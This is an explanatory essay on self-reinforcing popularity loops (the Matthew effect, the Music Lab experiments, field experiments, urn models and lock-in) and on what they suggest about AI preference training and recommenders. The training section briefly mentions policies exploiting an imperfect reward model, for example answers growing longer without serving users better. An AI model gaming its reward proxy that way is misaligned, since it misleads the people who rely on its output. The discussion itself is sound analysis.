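# Self-reinforcing popularity loops and what they predict about AI systems trained on feedback

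## Popularity loops and AI systems trained on feedback

In a popularity loop, each choice makes the same choice more likely the next time. People download songs that others have downloaded, cite papers that others have cited, and buy from sellers whom others have already tried. Sociologists call the underlying pattern cumulative advantage, meaning that an option's past success raises its chance of further success, whatever its merit. Since the earliest choices may be due to luck, such a loop can in principle make an ordinary option very popular.

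Developers train AI systems on feedback, much of it about outputs the systems themselves produced. Raters most often see what a chatbot already does most, and training on their judgements may make those behaviours even more frequent. This resembles a music chart, though the resemblance is easy to overstate. If the comparison holds, some habits of AI systems are accidents of early training. Otherwise, those habits have another cause, perhaps a small but steady bias in the feedback, and would return in a second training run.

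### Credit in science

The idea grew out of the study of scientific reputations. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said, somewhat against their own interest, that eminent scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. One physicist said that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have.

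Showing that credit is skewed requires comparing work of equal quality. Merton looked for such work in joint papers and in discoveries that two scientists had made independently. A sequel, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), quotes the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who fully shared the work on two papers, published them back to back and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin as senior author received about 525 citations, and the other about 310. Lewontin was then better known among the papers' readers, which suggests that his name drew citations. But one paper described a method and the other the results of applying it, so readers may have had more use for the results.

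Cumulative advantage is the broader principle, and Merton applied it to institutions as well as to people. Research centres with a strong record get more money and attract better students, which improves the record further. Six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but they had trained 69% of the PhDs who went on to win a Nobel prize. A self-reinforcing loop could explain that gap, but so could skill at spotting talent, which Merton thought the leading universities had. The definition in his 1988 essay allows both explanations, because the initial advantages that compound include trained capacity as well as position and resources. Under that definition, the winners need not be lucky, and the gaps widen only until some countervailing process dampens them.

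Suppose four honest sellers on a website offer the same lamp at the same price, and none has a review. The first buyer picks a seller at random and leaves a good review. The second buyer, wary of fraud, chooses the seller with the review and adds another. After fifty sales, one seller may have nearly all the business, even though the other three would have served buyers just as well.

### Unequal, unpredictable, inferior

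Accounts of such loops tend to mix several claims. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007), the sociologist Duncan Watts wrote that "tiny, random fluctuations can blow up" into enormous differences between competitors, and that a rerun of history would produce other stars. These are separate claims, and a reader could easily infer a third, that the stars we have are worse than the ones we missed.

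Inequality is the weakest of these claims, because sales can be very unequal without a loop, even if nobody copies anybody. If small differences in quality translate into large differences in sales, the best singer will far outsell the second best in every rerun. Economists call this the superstar effect. Salganik, Dodds and Watts pointed out in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) that this explanation assumes success follows directly from known quality, so it cannot explain why experts fail to pick hits in advance.

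An option's success is unpredictable to the extent that it differs between parallel worlds, meaning separate runs of one process from identical starting conditions. Salganik and colleagues created such worlds in their Music Lab experiments and found that visible download counts made hits both bigger and harder to predict. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who could not see the counts, so "quality" here means how often people choose an option when they cannot see what others chose, not its artistic worth.

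The strongest claim about popularity loops is that they produce lock-in, a lasting majority for the less appealing option. Lock-in requires more than a feedback effect. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt (2019) argues that it should be uncommon where people can weigh the crowd's choice against their own judgement. In this account of self-correction, many people lean towards a popular but worse option, yet enough resist that its lead shrinks, and the smaller lead then sways the next people less. In experiments with two options, *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports lock-in where the pull of a bare majority outweighs the difference in quality, and self-correction where it does not.

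A toy model, the Pólya urn, helps to separate the claims. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws, the share of black balls settles at a value that may be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The outcome is usually unequal and always unpredictable. But the leading colour can't be inferior, because the colours don't differ in quality.

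The urn also shows that it can be impossible to detect a feedback loop from a record of results alone. In *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) compare the urn with a process without feedback, in which a number *p* is picked at random between 0 and 1 and each ball is then drawn independently, black with probability *p*. The chance of two blacks in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, in the urn, and the average value of *p*², also 1/3, in the other process. The probabilities match for sequences of any length, so no statistical test on such sequences can tell the two processes apart. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also prove that for every model of fixed differences, there is a model that produces identical data by reinforcement alone.

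Rerunning the two processes from the same start can tell them apart. If the urn starts again with one red and one black ball, black may lose where it won before, whereas a second run with the same fixed *p* gives black about the same share as the first. Parallel worlds provide this kind of evidence, but Merton's figures on universities do not, because they come from a single history.

### How developers train a model on feedback

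A language model answers a prompt by drawing from a probability distribution over possible texts. Researchers call the model under training the policy, and by this they mean the distribution itself. Preference training adjusts the policy towards outputs that people, or a model imitating their judgements, prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

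1. Developers train a raw text-predicting model on example answers, roughly 10,000 of them in the early recipes, until it reliably answers questions. The result serves as the reference model, the starting point for what follows.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them. Developers use the comparisons (InstructGPT's covered 33,000 prompts) to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score and so takes the place of the people.
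3. The policy produces fresh answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more probable. This step repeats many times.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which simplifies the machinery but pursues the same objective.

The reward model is only an imitation of human judgement. A policy that chases its score without limit can end up with answers that score well and serve people badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving its probabilities away from the reference model, and this charge is the KL penalty. The policy π is to maximise

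E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, E is the average over the policy's own answers, π_ref is the reference model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Lambert also derives the best possible policy under this objective:

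π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with the same score therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model. The formula has no term for how often the policy produced an answer during training, so if training reached this optimum exactly, early luck would not affect the final probabilities. Chance within a training run can affect them only through the limited number of answers the policy samples or because training stops short of the optimum.

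For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of correctness. The model attempts each question several times, training makes the correct attempts more likely, and the process repeats on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. A question that the model always or never solves contributes nothing to training, because all the attempts earn the same reward. Lambert notes that many of these runs drop the KL penalty, since an automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model and developers want the policy to explore further. Without the penalty, the formula above no longer applies, and neither does the reassurance about luck drawn from it.

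Nor does training happen once. Leading models go through many rounds, and the outputs of one model often serve as training data for another.

Recommendation systems are older and simpler. They select a few videos, songs or products from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. The system estimates how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item, and displays the items with the highest estimates. Developers later retrain the system on users' responses, but there are none for items that nobody saw.

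### How far the comparison goes

The parts of a music chart have rough counterparts in each of these systems.

| | Music chart | Training run | Series of model versions | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | A song | A behaviour that some answers show, such as opening with praise | A behaviour that the earlier version showed, such as bringing up goblins unasked | An item in the catalogue |
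| Chooser | A listener | The policy, which samples answers, together with the reward model or check that scores them | The people and filters that select the next version's training data | The system that ranks items, together with the user who responds |
| Popularity | Share of all downloads so far | Share of the model's outputs with the behaviour | Share of the earlier version's outputs with the behaviour | Share of all clicks so far |
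| Quality | Share of downloads among listeners who see no counts | How often people prefer an answer with the behaviour to one without it, not knowing which is commoner | The same comparison, made afresh for each version | How often users pick the item when all items get equal display and no counts |
| Route from popularity to the next choice | Listeners see the counts | Common behaviours receive more of the feedback | Earlier outputs enter later training data | Popular items get better places |

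The popularity loop fits the training run least well. A listener who follows the crowd chooses a song because they treat its download count as evidence that it is good, or because they want to share what others are enjoying. By contrast, a policy update uses no tally of past answers, and the reward model scores an answer without any record of how common it is. In training, a behaviour's frequency mostly affects how often it receives feedback. Under on-policy sampling, where training uses outputs the model has just produced, a behaviour that appears in 40% of answers receives feedback forty times as often as one that appears in 1%. If that feedback is unfavourable, the behaviour becomes less common.

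I think training runs also differ from charts in ways that could make popularity loops harder to correct. In arguing for self-correction, Van de Rijt assumes that people can find unpopular options and remain free to pick them, and he explicitly sets aside limited shelf space and unequal media attention. A listener can scroll down to a song with no downloads, but a policy that almost never produces some behaviour gets almost no feedback on it, however good the behaviour is. Recommenders have the same problem with items they don't display. A crowd also contains stubborn people with their own tastes, whereas a single policy generates every answer in a training run. Neither the reassuring results about people nor the alarming ones automatically apply to AI training.

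### What makes a habit arbitrary

*Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment that parallels the case of the lamp sellers. In groups of four buyers and four sellers, 336 subjects played a trading game in which buyers chose whether to trust a seller, who could then deal honestly or cheat. When cheating was profitable, buyers returned to the seller they had last seen deal honestly 59% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. When cheating was not profitable, the figure fell to 17%, so fear of fraud drove the loop rather than a general urge to imitate.

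Frey and van de Rijt call the resulting inequality arbitrary when the sellers left out were no less trustworthy than the favourite. To test this, they split the buyers in some games into two pairs, and each pair could see only its own dealings. In many cases, a seller whom one pair used often got no business from the other. Both pairs faced the same four sellers, so the sellers' characters cannot easily explain the difference.

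Likewise, in AI, an arbitrary habit is a model behaviour that became common although alternatives were equally good or better by the standard the training was meant to serve. The reward model's score is only a proxy for that standard. Lambert notes that early preference training made answers longer, with marginal gains in people's rankings. If the longer answers helped users no more than short ones would have, their length was an arbitrary habit, even though it raised their score.

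A habit can be arbitrary without being random. If raters slightly preferred longer answers, answers would get longer in every parallel run, whereas a habit that started by luck would appear in only some runs. A loop can also spread a behaviour that was the best one available, in which case the habit is not arbitrary. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated runs from the same starting point, which take a lot of computation. Lambert estimates that a single experimental run in research on large-scale reinforcement learning takes 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time.

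## How much chance decides what becomes popular

Experimenters can rerun history inexpensively by offering people free music. Between October 2004 and March 2005, Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments on their Music Lab website, with 14,341 participants in all. Most were young Americans who came from Bolt, a website for teenagers. A visitor saw a menu of 48 songs, clicked on one, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

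The experiment had to use unknown music, because a famous band's existing popularity would have affected the results. Salganik and colleagues chose bands from a site where musicians posted their own work, leaving out those that toured widely. They showed the list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognised any band or song. They also asked participants whether they had heard of three bands that had missed the final list and an invented one, Peter on Fire. About 14% said they had heard of the invented band, much the same as for the real ones.

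In each experiment, the site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors, about 1,400 people, to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of bands and songs. It sent the rest to eight parallel worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The average visitor to a world played fewer than four of the 48 songs and downloaded one or two, and the counts were one of the few clues about which songs to play first.

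### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

A song's success is its market share *m*, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. It is the average difference in share between two songs, scaled to run from 0, when every song has the same share, to nearly 1, when one song has everything. For *S* songs whose shares add up to one,

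G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / 2*S*

A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. If a song takes 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences are 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so its unpredictability is 6 points. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs. The market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs.

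Two small groups will differ a little by chance even if nobody copies anyone, so this measure needs a baseline. Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent listeners into two halves of about 700, measured the difference between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Only unpredictability above this baseline can be an effect of the counts.

In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than the random halves did. Popularity was also more unequal in the worlds than among independent listeners. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the first experiment the Gini coefficient was 0.24 among independent listeners and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds.

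### From a shuffled grid to a ranked list

The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Inequality between songs rose sharply, with Gini coefficients between 0.45 and 0.56, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any world in the first. Salganik and Watts compare the change to the difference in income inequality between countries like France or Spain and countries like Nigeria or Peru. Among independent listeners, who saw the column in random order, the Gini coefficient was 0.19.

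Unpredictability rose too, by about 50%, although the evidence for this is weaker. A rise that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the new layout made no difference.

The layout affected which songs visitors played. In the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was then most popular, and about a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the ranked list, the chance was almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one in the middle. The top song in the list had both a high count and the position people look at first, so the second experiment cannot separate the two effects. Visitors were also slightly more likely to play the songs at the very bottom than those just above, perhaps because they liked obscure songs or because the ends of a list are easy to find. The first experiment, which used the grid, therefore gives a cleaner estimate of the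 effect of the counts alone, and that estimate is smaller.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data as two decisions, whether to play a song and whether to download it afterwards. They concluded that social influence mattered only for the first. If so, other people's choices affected which songs listeners tried but not which ones they liked, and a good song could fail by chance because too few people tried it.

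### What quality still decides

The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. In the New York Times article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 among independent listeners. It came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

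Quality still mattered. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of the first experiment, did the same for the second, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two lists. Averaging cancels much of the luck and leaves a stable ranking, but someone in a single world sees only that world's ranking and cannot average the luck out.

The best songs had the least predictable market share, because a good song might take a modest share in one world and a huge one in another. Rank was least predictable for middling songs, which had room to move up or down. Salganik and Watts infer that failure is easier to predict than success.

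They also asked how well a record executive could forecast each song's share in a world of the second experiment. Their measure of error adds up the gaps between forecast and actual share over all 48 songs, and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. An executive who guessed that every song would get an equal share would score 0.77. One who used each song's share among independent listeners as the forecast would score 0.65, which is only 16% lower.

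But the other 84% is not all chance. Downloads were much more unequal in the worlds than among independent listeners, so this forecast would be far off even if the download counts exaggerated differences in quality the same way in every world. An executive who allowed for the exaggeration should do better than 16%. Comparing the worlds with each other is a better way to judge the role of luck, because it requires no forecast.

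### Older listeners, false counts and party lines

Because teenagers may follow the crowd more than other people do, Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment in spring 2005 with 2,930 people, most of whom they recruited through e-mails to participants in an unrelated study. These listeners were older, more often male and more international than the previous group. They also liked the songs less, giving them 2.6 stars on average, compared with 3.3 before.

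Popularity in the worlds was again more unequal and more unpredictable than in the independent condition. It was about as unequal as before, but apparently less unpredictable than in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because the new visitors to the worlds played about seven songs each, twice as many as their predecessors, so fewer good songs went unnoticed. That explanation fits the reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues. But the estimate of unpredictability comes from a single pair of worlds, since this experiment had only two.

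The repetition also helps to tell luck from taste. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. With the older listeners it came sixth in one world and fifth in the other. It was also one of only two songs that older listeners were more likely than younger ones to download after hearing. The ballad probably did better because it suited the older listeners' tastes, whereas "Lockdown" rose and fell among people with the same tastes.

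Success in one market barely predicted success in the other. Using a world from the repetition to forecast one from the second experiment reduced the error by 2%, and the reverse forecast was slightly worse than guessing equal shares. Even the choices of independent listeners from the other group gave better forecasts. A chart reflects both its audience's tastes and chance events in its history, and neither necessarily carries over to another market. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons "purely suggestive" because they had not designed the experiments to make them.

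In a separate Music Lab experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let a market develop and then inverted the displayed popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, and listeners downloaded less overall. A whole chart would practically never invert by accident, so the experiment measures how well a false lead survives but provides little evidence about how often luck creates one.

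Macy, Deri and colleagues used parallel worlds to study politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). American Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on issues that had no established party line. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more in favour. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more in those worlds than among people who answered alone, and a position that Democrats favoured in one world could be favoured by Republicans in another. Early answers should matter much less on issues where people already know their party's position. The result suggests that some current party lines could have been reversed, but it cannot identify which ones.

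### Giving strangers an early success

Visitors to Music Lab lost nothing by following the crowd, but people may be more careful with their money or their signature. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil tested whether early success leads to more success on four working websites. They could not rerun the same Kickstarter project, so they gave an early success to randomly chosen recipients and compared them with the rest. The table combines the samples described by Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, with the percentages from a University College London press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

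| Website | Sample | Early success | Later success | Without the gift | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new, unfunded projects | A donation | At least one further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new, unrated reviews | A "very helpful" rating | A "very helpful" standing within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An award | At least one further award within five months | 31% | 40% |
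| Change.org (petitions) | 200 early-stage petitions | Twelve signatures | At least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

Chance picked the recipients, so they were on average no better than the others, and differences in merit cannot explain the gaps. On Kickstarter, the average number of later donations rose from 1.11 to 2.49, according to Healy.

These results are averages over many projects, each of which ran only once, so they show that early success helps but not how much a particular project's outcome could have varied. They also don't show bad work beating good work. The Epinions sample contained only reviews that the researchers had judged very helpful, and the Wikipedia editors were among the site's most productive. In those two experiments, luck determined which of several deserving people got recognition, much as it did among the equally honest sellers in Frey and van de Rijt's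 trading game.

In a second Kickstarter experiment, the researchers tested whether greater early success leads to proportionally greater later success. They gave some projects nothing, some a single donation of 1% of their goal, and some four such donations from separate donors. Other people then gave money to 32% of the projects with no gift, 74% of those with one donation, and 87% of those with four. The difference between no donation and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and four was not.

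The researchers read this as a sign of diminishing returns, and they doubt that cumulative advantage could produce extreme inequality unless people also differed in quality or in structural advantages. The second part of the evidence is weaker than the first. A gap of 13 percentage points may be real even if the sample was too small to confirm it. The measure also records only whether a project got at least one more donation, so a project that attracts thirty more donors counts the same as one that attracts a single donor. Once three quarters of projects get another donation, there is little room for improvement on this measure. The experiment does show that having no backers is a particular handicap.

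### Four hundred petitions

The weakest result of the four was on Change.org. Petitions with the twelve planted signatures gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, tried again with tighter control. They wrote 400 petitions asking American states to reduce economic inequality through taxes, one for each combination of 50 states, four proposals (such as a tax on millionaires) and two arguments (one moral, one economic). Sixty Stony Brook University students and staff who supported all of the petitions provided signatures, and each petition received 5, 23, 41 or 59 of these immediately after launch.

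The petitions were not a success. They gained about four outside signatures each, mostly from people who signed many of them, including one person who signed 321. Counting everybody, the number of planted signatures made no significant difference. Van de Rijt and colleagues then left out anyone who had signed more than one petition, on the grounds that such people probably did not judge each petition separately. Among the remaining signers, the average rose steadily with the number of planted signatures:

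| Planted signatures | Outside signatures, without repeat signers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

This trend was statistically significant but very small. Each planted signature brought in about 0.006 more, or roughly one for every 150. The loop could sustain a petition's growth on its own only if each signature brought in at least one other on average. At the measured rate, a thousand signatures would attract about six more, and those six would attract practically none.

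The contrast with Kickstarter, where one donation nearly doubled a project's chances, has at least two possible explanations. First, every petition in the experiment started with at least five signatures, because Change.org left petitions with fewer off its list of recent ones. The experiment therefore never tested the effect of a first signature, and on Kickstarter the first donation mattered most. Second, the experiment tested only the effect of seeing a larger number. The planted signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, and the volunteers had not spread the word among their friends. Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that greater exposure, or signatures from friends rather than strangers, could make the loop much stronger. Music Lab gives some support for this, since inequality jumped when popular songs also got the best places.

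### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a much larger field experiment, *Social Influence Bias* (2013), on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one up-vote, one down-vote or no added vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment with a planted up-vote than an untreated one. Comments with a planted up-vote ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

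The down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further down-votes, but they also prompted other readers to defend the comment. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant. Commenting on the experiment, Watts suggested that the asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes would make more sense if the site's readers were inclined to vote up anyway, and asked whether it would appear elsewhere. Planted up-votes attracted more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news.

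A planted vote could raise a comment's score by changing readers' opinions or just by bringing in readers who like to vote up. The experimenters could partly separate the two effects because they saw the same users vote many times, on comments with and without planted votes. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the planted votes drew more people into voting, but there was little evidence that they drew a different sort of person. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. This differs from what Krumme and colleagues found in Music Lab, perhaps because judging a comment takes less effort than judging a song, and voting takes almost none.

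### How long the experiments ran

The two main Music Lab experiments lasted 69 and 83 days, but the number of choices matters more than the number of days. A world in the first experiment ended with about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. In a market that small, a few early listeners make up a sizeable share of the total, so luck has more influence than it might have after a million downloads.

Salganik and Watts tracked inequality and unpredictability as people arrived, found that both were fairly level by the end, and expected that a longer experiment would have given much the same result. They may be right about the market as a whole, but the level figures do not rule out slow changes in the popularity of individual songs. The self-correction that van de Rijt describes could have been too gradual to show up among 700 people. In one world, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song,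 and inequality fell sharply. The effect faded, and that world finished with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, in line with the others. But the visitor had favoured no particular song, so this is little evidence about whether one song's lead would fade.

Salganik and colleagues note that advertising, critics and radio should make the loop stronger in real markets than in Music Lab. But the loop could also be weaker in real markets, because people can hear a song again and change their minds, whereas Music Lab counted each person's download of a song only once.

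The field experiments also had a short follow-up, just two weeks for the first set of petitions. The gap between petitions with and without planted signatures gradually widened during that time, and by the end signing had practically stopped. Two weeks is most of a petition's active life, so an early lead that lasts that long matters. A product review or a reputation can last for years, which gives later readers far more time to overturn a lucky start.

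## When an early lead lasts and when it is corrected

How strongly later choices respond to a lucky start determines whether they overturn it. In the Pólya urn, the response is exactly proportional, so a colour with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of gaining the next one. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923, according to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018).

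If an urn starts with one red and one black ball, any final share of red is equally likely, but most of the uncertainty disappears early. The chance of drawing five reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6, or 1/6, compared with 1/32 for five heads in a row from a fair coin. After five reds, the urn holds six red balls and one black. The probability that red's final share falls below any value *s* is then *s*⁶, so red ends in the majority with probability 1 − 0.5⁶, about 98%. On average, red's final share is 6/7, the same as its current share, so a proportional response preserves the lead on average without enlarging or correcting it.

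### Weaker and stronger feedback

*Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, by Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, varies the strength of the response with a single number, *k*. The chance that a colour gains the next ball is proportional to its number of balls raised to the power *k*. When *k* = 1, this is the Pólya urn. The table shows what happens in an urn with 90 red balls and 10 black.

| Power *k* | Chance that the next ball is red | Long run |
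|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | The shares return towards half and half |
| 1 | 90% | Red stays near its present share |
| 2 | 99% | One colour takes practically everything |

With *k* = 2, one colour may take over almost at once. Starting from one ball of each colour, the formula in Drinea and colleagues' paper gives a 54% chance that the first colour drawn also gains every later ball. If the first five draws are all red, the chance that black never gains a ball is about 84%, compared with zero in the Pólya urn.

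Small leads in a large urn also matter. *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes* (Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, 2004) calculates how often the leading colour goes on to a monopoly. With 105 red balls and 95 black, red wins 84% of the time at *k* = 1.5 and 89% at *k* = 2. In the Pólya urn, the same lead gives red a 76% chance of a final majority. The lead red needs for a given chance of winning grows only with the square root of the number of balls, so in an urn of 20,000, red has the same 89% chance at *k* = 2 with 50.25% of the balls. A lead that arises later can therefore be smaller in percentage terms and still decide the outcome.

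Even when feedback is weak, an option can remain first in a ranking indefinitely with a share hardly larger than its rival's. Oliveira and Spencer (2018), in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, describe a middle range, with *k* between 0.5 and 1, in which the shares approach half and half but one colour eventually stays ahead for good. Below 0.5, the two colours keep overtaking each other forever.

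### When use makes a technology better

The urn model leaves out preferences and quality. The economist W. Brian Arthur included both in a model of competing technologies, published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Arthur's model has two kinds of buyers, who arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose the first kind values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, the second kind has the opposite tastes, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises and falls at random. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its added value outweighs the second kind's preference for B, and every later buyer chooses A.

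One technology must eventually reach such a lead, but nobody can predict which. With these numbers, each wins half the time. If the second kind of buyer preferred B by only 1 point, A would need a lead of only 11, while B would still need 21, so A would win with probability 21/32, or about 66%. If adoption made a technology less valuable, for instance because it used up the best dam sites, buyers would increasingly choose whichever technology was behind, and the market would split evenly.

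Arthur calls such a market locked in when everyone chooses the same technology from some point on and a small subsidy cannot change that. A market can lock in to the worse technology even without bad luck. Suppose all buyers value A at 10 plus 0.01 for each earlier adoption of A, and B at 9 plus 0.05 for each earlier adoption of B. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 11, but B would have been worth 14 if those buyers had adopted it instead.

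Arthur's early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Christopher Sholes arranged it in 1873 to stop typing bars from jamming. Arthur describes it as inefficient for modern typing, and a rival layout from 1932 reportedly allows typing 35% faster. One history and one reported figure are weak evidence that rerunning history would produce a better keyboard. If Arthur's account is right, QWERTY also began with a practical advantage and stayed in use after that advantage was gone, so an entrenched habit need not have started by accident.

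In Arthur's model, a technology is worth more to buyers when others use it, so buyers who choose the popular one are not mistaking popularity for quality. Downloads do not make a song better, so a lasting majority for a worse song needs a different explanation.

### The influence curve

*The marginal majority effect*, by Gelastopoulos, Analytis, Le Mens and van de Rijt, uses an influence curve, *f*(*x*), to describe how people respond to popularity. The curve gives the probability that the next person chooses option A when a share *x* of earlier people chose it. A is the less appealing of two options, so at most half of people choose it when the two are equally popular (*f*(0.5) ≤ 0.5). The curve averages over the whole population, including people who copy the majority and people who ignore it.

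Suppose A has 80% of choices so far and the next person has a 60% chance of picking it. New choices will pull A's share below 80%. People may then be less inclined to pick A, which lowers its share further. A's share rises only where *f*(*x*), the probability that the next person picks A when its share is *x*, is greater than *x*. Lock-in is therefore possible exactly when *f*(*x*) rises above *x* somewhere beyond *x* = 0.5. A's share can then settle above 50%, at a point where *f*(*x*) drops back below *x*.

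The condition makes lock-in possible but not certain. B may get ahead first and stay ahead. In the Pólya urn, *f*(*x*) equals *x* everywhere, so any share can last. In the urn with *k* = 2, *f*(*x*) is greater than *x* between 50% and 100%, so any majority tends to grow.

Van de Rijt gives an example of a lead that fades. Only 15% of people would choose A if they could not see what others chose, but by chance 95% of the first group do. The next group weighs its own taste and the crowd's choices equally, so 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the groups are equal in size, A's overall share is now 75%. The third group therefore chooses A 45% of the time, and A's share keeps falling towards 15%.

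This correction can be slow. A keeps its overall majority until the seventh group has chosen, and after a hundred groups it still has 24%, because the early choices are still counted. If people gave nine tenths of the weight to the crowd and one tenth to their own taste, A's share would eventually fall towards 15%, but halving its excess over 15% would take about a thousand times as many choices as people had already made. Van de Rijt accepts that a crowd may be wrong for a long time before it corrects itself, long enough for someone to profit. In a market that lasts a few months, slow correction can look the same as lock-in.

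With this kind of averaging, the curve is a straight line, and it never crosses into the lock-in region as long as people give their own taste any weight. In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier instead assume that people over-respond to a majority, as in the urn with *k* = 2. If 30% of people would choose the worse option on their own, lock-in becomes possible in this model once the crowd's weight reaches about 0.73. Below that weight, the worse option's lead shrinks, however large it is at the start. Whether people correct a false lead therefore depends on the shape of their response to the crowd as well as its strength.

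### What a bare majority can do

The curve may also jump at 50%, because some people look only at which option is ahead and react to a 51% majority as they would to a 95% one. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the size of this jump the marginal majority effect, *M*. They prove that lock-in is possible whenever *M* is greater than the difference in appeal, *d*, which is the gap between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular.

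Suppose 45% of people choose A at a tie and 55% choose B, so *d* is 10 percentage points. If the jump is 20 points, A's chance is 35% when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. In that case, if A's share reaches 51% by accident, it grows to 55% and stays there, as long as the curve is flat above the tie. If the jump is only 6 points, A's chance just above the tie is 48%, so the lead disappears. A 20-point jump occurs if a fifth of people follow the majority and the rest ignore it.

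A curve without a jump can also permit lock-in if it is steep enough. Gelastopoulos and colleagues use the logistic curve, a common model of choice between two options:

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*)) · exp(*b*(1 − 2*x*)))

The number *b* sets how strongly past choices influence new ones. With *d* = 0.2, 40% of people choose A at a tie, and the threshold for lock-in is about *b* = 3. At *b* = 2, if A has 90% of past choices, it gets only 77% of new ones, so its share falls. At *b* = 4, it gets 94% and its share grows. But even at *b* = 4, A must first reach a share of just over 60% by luck, because a smaller lead shrinks. If it does, it ends with about 96%.

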